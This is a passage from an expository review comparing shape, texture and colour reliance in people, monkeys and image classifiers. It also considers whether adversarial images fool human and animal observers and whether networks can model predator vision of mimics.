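- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour and so smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

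Twenty people classified the pictures by clicking on written names instead of icons. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each receiver kept, as a percentage.

| Receiver | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
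| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy on images with little texture, but only 28% when the small squares making up each image were shuffled. People also found the shuffled images hardest, but did much better on them than the network. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance.

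The gap between people and the newer networks depends partly on the scoring. A network's answer counted as correct only if its confidence exceeded 0.5. When the researchers accepted the top answer at any confidence, ConvNeXtV2's figure for local shape rose from 65% to 75%, almost the same as people's. The basic ResNet50 improved only from 28% to 36%.

Shuffling also creates straight seams between the squares. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the seams from an 8 × 8 grid onto unshuffled photographs. The seams alone reduced the basic ResNet50's accuracy to 54%, about half as large a drop as shuffling caused, which reduced it to 7%. ConvNeXtV2's accuracy was 91% with the seams alone and 35% with shuffling. The basic network's reliance on local shape is therefore probably weaker than the 28% suggests.

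### Putting the damage on one scale

The alterations also differ in strength, which is a larger problem. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left 18% of the original shape information, while the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture. A network that relied equally on both cues could lose more accuracy from the shuffling simply because it removes more of the shape than the filter removes of the texture.

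Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this with an index of how much an alteration blurs the boundaries between classes. They describe each picture with handcrafted features, which are measurements that engineers specify instead of letting a network learn them. These record how strongly the picture varies at several scales in each of its regions. A statistical method then reduces the measurements to at most 15 numbers, chosen to separate the 16 categories of unaltered pictures. The index is

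index = 1 − J(suppressed) / J(clean)

where J = between-class scatter / within-class scatter. To get the between-class scatter, take the squared distance from each class's average to the overall average, multiply it by the number of pictures in the class, and add up the results. The within-class scatter is the sum of the squared distances from each picture to its own class's average.

Suppose one number describes each picture, and two cats have the values 1 and 3 and two dogs 7 and 9. The class averages are 2 and 8, and the overall average is 5. The between-class scatter is 2 × 9 + 2 × 9 = 36 and the within-class scatter is 4, so J is 36/4 = 9. If an alteration moves the cats to 2 and 4 and the dogs to 6 and 8, the between-class scatter falls to 2 × 4 + 2 × 4 = 16 and the within-class scatter stays at 4. J falls to 16/4 = 4, and the index is 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56. An index of 0 means the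 classes are as easy to separate as before.

Jiang and colleagues blurred the same kind of photographs to reduce texture and warped them to disrupt shape, each at many strengths, and compared the two at equal values of the index. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. The researchers concluded that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

Jiang and colleagues are right to object to comparing unequal alterations, but matching them may not be what reversed the result, because they also changed both alterations. They replaced the shuffled squares with smooth warping and the bilateral filter with an ordinary Gaussian blur. Even without matching, at one fixed setting of each, ResNet50 kept less accuracy under blur (64%) than under warping (72%), and so did three of the other four networks. An ordinary blur also softens contours. On one measure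 of edge structure, where an unaltered picture scores 1, their blurred pictures scored 0.57, while the pictures from the bilateral filter had scored 0.86. Some of the accuracy that the networks lost under blur may therefore be due to damaged shape.

The index's measurements depend on where things are in the picture, so moving a contour could change them a great deal even if the object remains easy to recognise. Jiang and colleagues criticise earlier measures of shape for the same sensitivity, because shifting a picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers their scores. If the index exaggerates the damage from warping, it pairs each warped picture with a blurred one that is more seriously damaged, and the networks will seem to depend on texture.

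The researchers also calculated J(clean) from the same 800 pictures they had used to choose the 15 numbers. J(clean) is probably too high as a result, because they started from up to 512 values per picture, which is enough to separate even arbitrary groups of 800 pictures to some extent. The index should be close to 0 for new, unaltered photographs, so calculating it for them would show the size of this error. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the alterations and features they chose.

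People's accuracy would be a more natural scale. Researchers could choose a blur and a warp that lower people's accuracy equally, then test which one lowers a network's accuracy more. Until someone does this, the reply gives good reason to doubt that convolutional networks rely more on shape than on texture, but it doesn't establish the reverse. It also doesn't affect comparisons between receivers on the same altered pictures. Shuffling the squares lowered the basic ResNet50's accuracy much more than people's, however much information it destroyed.

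### Why preference and reliance can differ

Even without these problems, a network could give texture more weight but still rely on shape. For example, a classifier might give a class 3 points for a matching texture and 2 for a matching shape. The shape might be clear in every ordinary photograph, but the texture in only half.

In a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, the texture gives "elephant" 3 points and the shape gives "cat" 2, so the classifier always chooses the class that matches the texture. Removing the texture from ordinary photographs does not lower accuracy, because the correct class still gets 2 points and the others get none. Removing the shape leaves half of the photographs with no cue, and the classifier has to guess on those. The classifier therefore shows a complete preference for texture when the cues conflict, but relies entirely on shape when judged by how removing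 each cue affects its accuracy.

Cue preference is usually a better guide than cue reliance to whether a partial match will succeed. A hoverfly has a wasp's colours on a fly's body, so its cues point to different classes, and the result depends on which cue the observer favours. Cue reliance can be badly misleading here. The imaginary classifier doesn't need texture at all, yet an elephant's skin fools it whenever the skin is clearly visible. Reliance is more useful for deciding which cues an imitator must include.

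Some partial matches, such as an outline on a blank page, contain nothing that points to another class, so they succeed only if the remaining cue is enough by itself. Burgert and colleagues tested this by removing two cues at once from ordinary photographs. A ResNet50 kept the most accuracy when only shape remained, less with only texture, and almost none with only colour. These results again depend on how thoroughly each alteration removed its cue. None of these tests varied the cues as freely as the chick experiment, which combined four traits of printed insects independently.

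### What the shape share leaves out

An imitator succeeds only if the receiver chooses the target, and the shape share doesn't measure how likely that is. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network whose answers match the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time has the same shape share as one whose answers match them 80% and 20% of the time. The share can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising texture, even if it hasn't become better at recognising shape.

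The measured preference for texture also depends on which labels are considered. When Kim and colleagues considered all 1,000 ImageNet labels, convolutional networks matched the texture in 21% of the conflict pictures and the shape in 4%. When they considered only a preselected set of classes, as the original test does, the figures were 30% and 20%. By these averages, shape accounts for 16% of the matches with the full list and 40% with the short one. The networks matched texture more often in both cases, but with the full list they matched neither texture nor shape in about three quarters of the pictures.

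Many of the pictures are also hard for people to identify. In a study with 88 participants, Kim and colleagues measured how consistently people named each cue, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures. People's strong preference for shape in the original experiment may therefore come partly from their difficulty identifying the textures.

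Kim and colleagues made a replacement with 6,000 pictures. Ten of its classes, such as hourglasses, have a distinctive shape, and ten, such as strawberries, have a distinctive texture. Each picture contains only one cue. The score uses the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all its labels:

sensitivity = average of (1 / rank of the correct label)

A network that ranks the correct label first for one picture and second for another scores (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Convolutional networks correctly classified 46% of the shape pictures and 63% of the texture pictures. For a standard ResNet50, texture made up 49% of the combined sensitivity, compared with 77% in the conflict test. But the two cues never compete in these pictures, so the new test measures whether each cue is enough by itself, not which cue the network prefers. The result also depends on the chosen classes, since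 an hourglass is easier to recognise from its outline than most objects.

### Outlines without any texture

Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, asked how far shape alone can take a network. Their pictures contain a single plain shape on a black background. They describe its outline with a Fourier series,

z(t) = sum of c_k × e^(ikt), for k from −K to K

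where z(t) is a point that travels once around the outline as t goes from 0 to 2π. Each term adds a circular motion, and the number c_k sets its size and starting position. Low values of k produce the general form and high values add fine wiggles. A program adjusts the c_k step by step to raise the network's confidence in a chosen class.

With K above 20, the program found an outline that the network accepted for more than 96% of ImageNet classes on most of the seven networks studied, and for about 90% on Swin, a transformer. A convolutional network therefore does not need texture to accept a picture. But these outlines were optimised, and networks do much worse on ordinary ones. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks were far less accurate than people on plain black silhouettes of real objects.

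The detail of the outline seems to matter more than its overall shape. For "ice bear", the ImageNet name for a polar bear, ResNet50's confidence was 1% when K was 5 and 99% when K was 25. The added wiggles could represent paws and ears, which would make the outline a partial match under case (a), shared properties. They could also form an unnatural pattern, case (c), that activates the network's filters much as a texture would. Wang and colleagues describe an outline for "tench" as recognisably a fish and one for "golden retriever" as more abstract, but they are reporting only their own impression. Asking people to name the outlines, or testing them on a network that wasn't used to make them, would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

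### What training and architecture change

Convolutional networks' preference for texture depends on their training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet50 trained on these pictures had a shape share of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training. It was also more accurate on most kinds of distorted images, though not on blurred ones.

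A network can have a higher shape share without having learned how the parts of an object fit together. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make sets of 16 squares that form different objects in two arrangements, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network gets credit only if it recognises both. A network that ignores the arrangement, like the text classifier that ignored word order, must give both pictures the same answer. With nine possible categories, guessing would succeed about 1% of the time.

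Adversarial training and training on repainted pictures both greatly raised the shape share but barely changed this score. Kim and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training increased the shape share in the conflict test but did not make networks more sensitive to either cue in their own test. In both studies, the shape share seems to have risen largely because the networks responded less to texture.

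The transformers that did best on the rearranged squares had learned either without class labels, like DINOv2, or from captioned pictures, like SigLIP. Two transformers of the same size had almost equal accuracy on ImageNet (76% and 75%), but the one trained on class labels scored 24% on the squares and SigLIP scored 78%. A transformer's design therefore isn't enough to produce a high score on the squares. Exchanging information between distant tiles does seem to help. When Doshi and colleagues let each tile in the middle layers of DINOv2 exchange information only with its near neighbours, the score dropped sharply, but blocking only the near neighbours had little effect.

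The removal tests also suggest that training matters more than design. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary vision transformer did about as well as a ResNet50 with modern training, and CLIP came closest to people. But modern training didn't help every network, since MobileNetV3 kept only 22% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, five transformers kept an average of 84% of their accuracy under both blur and warping, while five convolutional networks kept 68% under blur and 72% under warping. The transformers' features also lost less of their ability to predict activity in people's visual cortex. The two groups differed in training as well as design, so the comparison can't show which was responsible.

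### Medical and satellite pictures

Which cue a network relies on also depends on what distinguishes its classes. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50s from scratch on five collections of medical pictures and five of satellite or aerial pictures. Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the medical collections, which is plausible for stained tissue and skin lesions. This is consistent with Dreyer and colleagues' finding that adding red misled a melanoma classifier. Chest X-rays were an exception because they have no colour to remove. On the satellite collections, reducing texture hurt performance much more than it did on everyday photographs. A field or a residential area has no characteristic outline, so a network has to identify it mostly by its surface pattern.

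The same filter may remove more of the information a classifier needs from a picture of a field than from one of a dog, so the comparison reflects the pictures as much as the networks. Earlier training on ImageNet also affects the results. Satellite classifiers that started from an ImageNet network lost up to 20% less performance than those that did not when the researchers removed texture or colour.

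ImageNet classes differ in a similar way. For 88% of them, disrupting local shape hurt classification more than reducing texture did, but classifying corn, zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls depended unusually little on local shape. An input that copies only a surface pattern should be more likely to pass for classes like these.

### Coarse and fine detail

Researchers can describe cues by their spatial frequency without deciding what counts as shape or texture. Spatial frequency measures how many times the brightness rises and falls across a picture. A cat's fur consists mostly of high frequencies and its overall form mostly of low ones, although a sharp outline contains both.

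Imagen, an image generator that researchers had turned into a classifier, had a shape share of 99%, higher than people's. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) used blur, which removes high frequencies, to explain this result. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels before classifying it, which also removes fine detail. Some researchers had suspected instead that learning to generate images makes a network more like a person. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also reports that generative networks lean more towards shape, with large differences between classes.

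Wolff and colleagues therefore blurred the pictures for a version of OpenCLIP trained to classify rather than generate. Its shape share started at 60% and rose steadily as the blur increased, enough to account for Imagen's result. Its mistakes also became more like people's. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete, its score rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.31 for Imagen. The similarity in mistakes matters because blur could raise the shape share merely by erasing the texture.

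The best amount of blur roughly matched the detail that people can detect in a picture shown for a fifth of a second. So people and networks may have differed in the original experiment partly because the networks received every pixel, while people saw a small image briefly. Testing people with larger pictures and more time would show whether they still choose shape so consistently.

Relying on human-like spatial frequencies doesn't seem to make a network robust. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to classify pictures while also imitating recorded activity in a region of the human visual cortex. These networks resist adversarial noise better than ordinary ones, especially if the activity comes from later stages of visual processing. To measure which frequencies each network depended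 on, the researchers analysed the noise that fooled it, since noise limited in size should be concentrated in the frequencies the network is most sensitive to.

Earlier work had found that people rely heavily on a band of medium spatial frequencies to recognize objects. In this study, that band was 28 to 56 cycles across the picture. Among the brain-guided networks and their controls, the more robust networks relied more on this band, with a rank correlation of 0.98. They also relied more on the lowest frequencies and less on the highest.

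Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to favour particular frequency bands by scrambling all the other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training pictures. The networks shifted towards the chosen band, but favouring the medium band, alone or together with the lowest, made them less robust. Favouring low frequencies alone helped slightly at best, even though it changed the networks' frequency use far more than brain guidance had. Shao and colleagues think the frequency shift under brain guidance is a by-product of learning more human-like features. A frequency band specifies only the scale of the detail, and a network can find many different cues at the same scale.

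## Do inputs that fool machines also fool people and other animals?

People still see a panda in the altered photograph that a network labels "gibbon", but this doesn't show that the alteration has no effect on them. The panda is so obvious that a slight bias towards "gibbon" wouldn't change their answer when they are asked to name the animal. To detect a slight bias, researchers have to make the right answer harder to see or stop people from giving it.

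### A glimpse of an aeroplane

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool ten convolutional networks at once, since a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool an observer that was not used to make it. Each network received the picture through a filter that blurs it away from the centre, as the eye does. Most of the changes were limited to 32 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. People could see changes of this size, but with unlimited time they generally still labelled the pictures correctly.

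In the experiment, 38 people saw pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and chose between two labels. In one test, neither label was correct. For example, a person might see an aeroplane with noise that made networks label it "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the noise only made the picture harder to recognise, people would choose the networks' label half the time. They chose it significantly more often than that for all three pairs of labels (cat and dog, spider and snake, and broccoli and cabbage).

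The noise also caused mistakes when one of the labels was correct. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the noise upside down, which kept its strength but misaligned it with the picture. The upside-down noise changed the answers of two other networks less than 1.5% of the time. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 22 made more mistakes when the noise was the right way up than when it was upside down.

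*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports, apparently from the same data, that the noise raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down version. Another 50 people, who had unlimited time to sort the cats from the dogs, still made more errors with the noise the right way up (13.5%, compared with 8.9%). Veerabadran and colleagues concede that some of the original effect may come from the noise hiding important details, which upside-down noise would miss.

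### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues then tried much fainter noise and let people look for as long as they liked. In their most informative experiment, a person saw two versions of one photograph side by side. The researchers had altered one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", but the photograph could show something unrelated, such as an omelette. In some rounds the person had to pick the more cat-like version and in others the more truck-like one, so someone who always chose the sharper picture would be right only half of the time.

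People picked the version that the noise favoured 52% of the time when the changes were at most 2 steps out of 255. A network that the researchers had not used to make the noise did so 85.3% of the time. With 389 participants, the 2-point difference from guessing is statistically reliable. The difference grew with stronger noise and averaged about 6 points over strengths from 2 to 16 steps.

These figures show that people are sensitive to the noise, but not that it fools them. Both versions were of the same omelette, so people couldn't use the picture's main content to choose between them. When people classified single altered pictures, they made few errors, even at 16 steps.

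The noise may sway people because it contains faint pieces of real objects. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) extended the earlier work of Menn and Lee by averaging, for each photograph, 2,700 adversarial changes made with 270 networks. People who saw only the averaged change chose the right class from a list of 20 with 80.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 5%. As in the earlier work, though, they recognised the original object, not the class that the network mistook it for.

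Edges also seem to affect how people see altered images. Veerabadran and colleagues compared changes made with a transformer to changes made with a convolutional network of similar accuracy. People usually found the transformer's changes more like the target, and those changes followed edges more closely. But this difference in edges predicted people's choices only weakly, with a correlation of 0.16.

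### Guessing what a machine would say

Fooling images are a different test, because they don't start from a photograph of something else. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people 48 of the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved, told them that a machine had labelled each one, and asked them to guess the label. When people chose between the machine's label and a label from another of the patterns, they picked the machine's label 74% of the time. When people could choose from all 48 labels, Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of them agreed with the machine more often than chance.

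Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the 88% is a share of people and doesn't measure how often each person agreed with the machine. A person who matched the machine on 2 of the 48 patterns counted as agreeing, and so did half of those who matched it once. About 45% of people guessing blindfolded would therefore count as agreeing. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of images on which people and the machine gave the same answer.

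| Images | What people chose between | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns | Machine's label and a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns | Machine's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, guessing the machine's label | 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Evolved patterns, "What is this?" | 48 labels | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Evolved noise | 8 images for one label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
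| Altered handwritten digits | 9 digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch in one corner | Machine's label and a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface | Machine's label and a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

People could guess a machine's label for an image without seeing the resemblance themselves. Someone who supposes that machines go by colour, for example, could choose "bagel" for a golden blob that doesn't look like a bagel to them. Zhou and Firestone tested this by leaving the machine out of the instructions and asking "What is this?" Agreement with the machine's labels hardly changed, so people probably weren't relying on a theory about machines.

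But the participants still had to pick from a list, and they could pick "bagel" as the best label for a blob without recognising a bagel in it. Zhou and Firestone similarly distinguish looking like something from looking to be it. A cloud can look like a dog without anybody taking it for one. They point out that a network can't express this difference because it must choose a label. It could still spread its confidence over many labels, but for these patterns it often didn't.

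The choice of labels also affects how much people seem to agree with the machine. The network labelled one pattern containing a bright orange curve "volcano". Dujmović and colleagues offered people "volcano" together with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could all involve an orange curve. For ten patterns with rival labels chosen this way, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. With random rivals, they agreed 49.8% of the time. The network was more than 99% confident even though its list of 1,000 classes included all the rivals.

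The researchers picked the rivals by eye to be difficult, so 28.5% is close to a worst case, while random rivals make the task too easy. Both results fit the idea that people and the network respond to a shared property but give it different weight. An orange curve lets people narrow the possibilities to a handful, while the network picks a single answer from the curve alone.

Dujmović and colleagues made noise images by adjusting the pixels step by step to fool one of two networks. For every image, people chose the network's label no more often than chance. The researchers also collected patterns that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. When people chose between that shared label and difficult alternatives, they picked it slightly less often than chance. An image can therefore fool many networks without containing anything that people would accept as the target.

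### Changes designed with a robust classifier

Robust classifiers produce changes that affect people far more. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used a ResNet50 to alter photographs of animals, then showed each result for a fifth of a second. People chose from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. The size of a change was

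size = √(sum of the squared changes to all colour values)

where black is 0 and white is 1. The limit was 30, which is the size of turning 300 pixels from black to white. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a picture, it would change each by about 20 steps out of 255.

Changes generated with an ordinary ResNet50 hardly affected people's answers. With an adversarially trained ResNet50, changes meant to disrupt the original category led people to choose a different one about 90% of the time. Changes meant to suggest a particular category led people to choose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target, within the same limit, had no effect. The generated changes were therefore a much more efficient way to suggest the target than adding part of a real photograph, just as the patches made by Casper and colleagues worked better than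 small pictures of the target.

The changes still had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted a second robust network. Showing the pictures for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference, so the effect doesn't depend on brief viewing, whereas the effect that Elsayed and colleagues found largely did.

These people may not have been fooled. If a network adds a dog's face to a picture of a crab, "dog" may be a reasonable answer. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing people's quick answers with those they gave with more time, but that comparison doesn't help when the change also affects the answers people give with more time. The results are better described as evidence that a robust network has learned some of the cues that people use.

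### Altering what a monkey's brain cells respond to

Researchers have used the same approach on macaques, whose visual system resembles the human one. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that responds to objects. For each site, they looked for the small change to a picture that altered the response most, and calculated

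sensitivity = change in response / standard deviation of responses to ordinary pictures

averaged over many pictures. Dividing by the standard deviation allows a comparison with the units of a network, whose activity has no natural scale.

Nobody can directly calculate which image change would most affect a living brain's responses, so Guo and colleagues fitted a robust network to recordings from the monkey's brain and used it to design changes. They showed the monkey the changed images, refitted the network to the new responses, and repeated the process over six days. By the end, the smallest changes moved the responses 2.7 times as much as on the second day.

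The sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than those of two robust networks. The gap between the sites and the robust networks may be larger than measured, because the researchers attacked the networks with full knowledge of their weights but had only an approximation of the monkey's brain.

Many sites respond more to some categories than to others. A change of size 2.5, about the same as turning two pixels from black to white, was typically enough to make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its favourite. With changes of size 10, the sites fired 310 times a second on average, compared with 216 for their favourite categories. These pictures usually did not look like the favourite category. They are supernormal stimuli for a small group of brain cells, much as excess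 yellow is for the wasp program.

However, exciting the cells at one site may barely change the monkey's judgment, which presumably depends on many cells. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) designed pictures to change activity at a chosen set of sites while leaving others alone. The effects in macaques matched the network's predictions and were concentrated at the chosen sites.

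An earlier experiment tested the animals' choices as well. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020) fitted a network to macaque cells that respond to faces, then used it to push pictures towards another category, such as from a human face to a monkey's. Both monkeys and people shifted their answers as the network predicted. The changes were visible, so people could probably also have guessed which way others would answer.

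### When two robust classifiers disagree

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) accept this evidence and cite a 2026 experiment by Prince and colleagues in which robust networks controlled brain activity better than ordinary ones. But they argue that such results can come from a partial overlap, since a robust network may respond to some of the changes that sway people and still categorize things differently.

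One test uses controversial stimuli, which are images made so that two classifiers confidently give different answers. Golan and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 with digits and small photographs. When a robust network and an ordinary one gave different answers, people tended to agree with the robust one. People often couldn't recognise anything in images made to separate two robust networks.

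Reznik and colleagues kept their images recognisable by searching through the pictures that BigGAN can draw. The search gave one classifier a target class A and the other a different class B, and adjusted BigGAN's input to reduce

loss = −ln p₁(A) − ln p₂(B)

where p₁ and p₂ are the confidences of the two classifiers. If the first is 90% confident in "lion" and the second is 90% confident in "race car", the loss is 0.21. If both are 98% confident in "lion" and give "race car" 1%, the loss is 4.6. The loss is low only when each classifier is confident in its own target.

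The study used four robust classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, which form six pairs. With eight classes and three images per combination, this produced 1,008 images. Sixty people chose between the two target classes without a time limit, and ten of them judged each image.

The four classifiers matched people's choices 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6% of the time on images designed to make them disagree with another network. The majority choice of the other people who saw an image matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

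Part of this seemingly damning result is arithmetic. If one classifier answers "lion" and the other "race car", a person who must choose between the two always agrees with exactly one of them. The two classifiers' rates of agreement with people must therefore average 50%, whatever people see in the images, and the four figures do average exactly 50%. The figures therefore can't be used to measure how far robust classifiers as a group are from people.

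The experiment could have shown that one of the four classifiers predicted people's choices better than the others. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. No classifier came near this with real people, and even in the most uneven pair, people agreed with one network only 57.9% of the time. So none of the four predicted people's choices well on these images, and none was clearly better than the others.

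Networks not used in the search provide stronger evidence, because their average agreement with people is not mathematically fixed. Reznik and colleagues tested another 17 robust classifiers on all the images. On average, these classifiers agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the classifiers exceeded chance by a little over half as much as people did. The more robust classifiers agreed with people no more often than the less robust ones.

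Even this comparison may favour people. The search looked for images on which robust classifiers disagree, and the 17 others probably respond to images in much the same way as the four it used. Pairs of the 17 agreed only 67.2% of the time, no more often than a classifier agreed with a person. Nobody searched for images on which people disagree, and such images would presumably lower the 81.3% agreement between people. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that people may have individual weaknesses of this kind, which are hard to find because nobody can run a search on one person's visual system. The 14-point gap therefore applies to these images and is probably larger than the gap for ordinary photographs.

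The results are compatible with those from altered photographs. Adversarial training may teach a network to use the same cues as people for images close to real photographs. It doesn't directly teach the network about images far from any photograph, such as a blend of a lion and a race car, on which people still tend to agree.

### Do people, monkeys and networks find the same pictures hard?

Researchers can also use ordinary pictures to distinguish receivers, if they compare which pictures each receiver gets wrong as well as how many. For example, two birds could each mistake a tenth of hoverflies for wasps but be fooled by different hoverflies.

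Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compared networks with macaques picture by picture. They used recordings of 100 brain cells from each of two monkeys that had looked at 3,200 pictures in eight classes. For a pair of classes, such as cars and planes, they proceeded as follows:

1. Find the weighted sum of the cells' activity that best separates cars from planes.
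2. Calculate this sum for every picture. A high value means that the activity strongly suggests a car, and a middling value means that it is ambiguous.
3. Do the same for the other monkey or for a network, using the network's last layer of features.
4. Correlate the two sets of values within each class, and average over all classes and pairs.

Noise in the recordings lowers any correlation, so the researchers divided each correlation by how well one half of a receiver's cells or units predicted the other half. If recordings from two monkeys correlated at 0.3 and the two halves of each monkey's cells correlated at 0.6, the corrected value would be 0.5.

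The two monkeys had a corrected correlation of 0.57 with each other, though this is a single comparison because there were only two animals. The average correlation between 43 ordinary networks and the monkeys was 0.29, and networks that were more accurate on ImageNet generally resembled the monkeys less. Adversarial training made networks more like one another but no more like the monkeys. The monkeys weren't classifying anything, so the "decisions" attributed to them are those that a statistical program could make from their brain activity.

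This is hard to reconcile with robust networks' success in controlling such cells, but the experiments used networks differently. Guo and colleagues fitted theirs to the monkey's responses, which changed the weight of each feature, whereas Qian and colleagues found the weights that best separated the classes. A network may therefore contain features that predict the responses of a monkey's brain cells without relying on those features as the monkey's brain does.

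For people, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared errors on pictures that other researchers had blurred, faded or otherwise distorted. They put the distortions on one scale according to how much each lowered people's accuracy, which the tests of shape and texture had not done. With accuracy p converted to ln(p / (1 − p)), the score is

score = (mean for distorted pictures − mean for clean pictures) / standard deviation for clean pictures

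If accuracy fell from 95% to 80% and the standard deviation was 0.5, the score would be (1.39 − 2.94) / 0.5, or about −3.1. Distortions that reduced people to guessing formed a separate group, which is of little use for judging whether networks see as people do.

One measure is whether two receivers, human or machine, fail on the same pictures more often than their accuracy would predict. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of pictures, so only agreement beyond that counts. No type of network matched people as well as people matched one another, though networks trained on captioned pictures, like CLIP, came closest most consistently. A second measure compares which wrong label two receivers choose when both are wrong. On that measure, several networks came close to the level of agreement between people on moderately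 difficult pictures.

### Can a network stand in for a predator's eye?

A network that responded to insects the way a bird does could rate thousands of mimics without feeding experiments. The experiments with people and macaques suggest that we can't assume a network does this just because it classifies well. Predicting the brain's response to ordinary photographs isn't enough either. A 2025 conference abstract, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, describes networks that predicted activity in people's visual cortex fairly well, but whose predictions often changed dramatically after alterations that people can't see.

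Cameras record red, green and blue to suit human eyes, but many birds also see ultraviolet, so a photograph may lack a cue that a bird would use. A network may also weight features differently from a bird. Colour mattered most to the chicks that pecked at printed insects, but a basic ResNet50 loses little accuracy without colour on everyday photographs. Such a network could easily overrate a wasp-shaped insect in the wrong colours. Retraining it on photographs of wasps and flies would change the weights, but it would favour whichever features separate the photographs, and these may not be the ones birds look at.

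The lack of scribbles on cuckoo finch eggs helped a statistical classifier recognise them, but it seemed not to matter to prinias. Only tests on the birds themselves can show whether a difference found by a classifier matters to them.

The weight an animal gives each feature also changes with context, while a trained network normally represents a picture with the same features every time. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which people had to pick the odd one out from a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. With a picture of a deer as context, they chose the canoe, presumably because the deer drew their attention to the animals. A standard comparison of network features gave the dog as the answer. Adjusting the weights according to the context picture improved predictions of people's choices by up to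 15%. Blue tits likewise needed either one colour or two to mistake a mimic for its target, depending on which other prey they had learned about.

A better stand-in would learn from the animal's own choices. Researchers could fit several networks to the order in which great tits opened the dishes with printed insects. The networks might all predict that order well and still disagree about new insect forms. The method of Reznik and colleagues could then find the insects on which two networks disagree most. Printing these insects and offering them to the tits would show which network, if either, had learned the cues the birds use.

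Even a network that passed would model only the bird's vision. It could rank insects by how wasp-like they look to a great tit, but it couldn't predict which ones the tit would risk attacking. A network fitted to how tits respond to plastic wasps, which can't sting, would probably predict too many attacks on real hoverflies.
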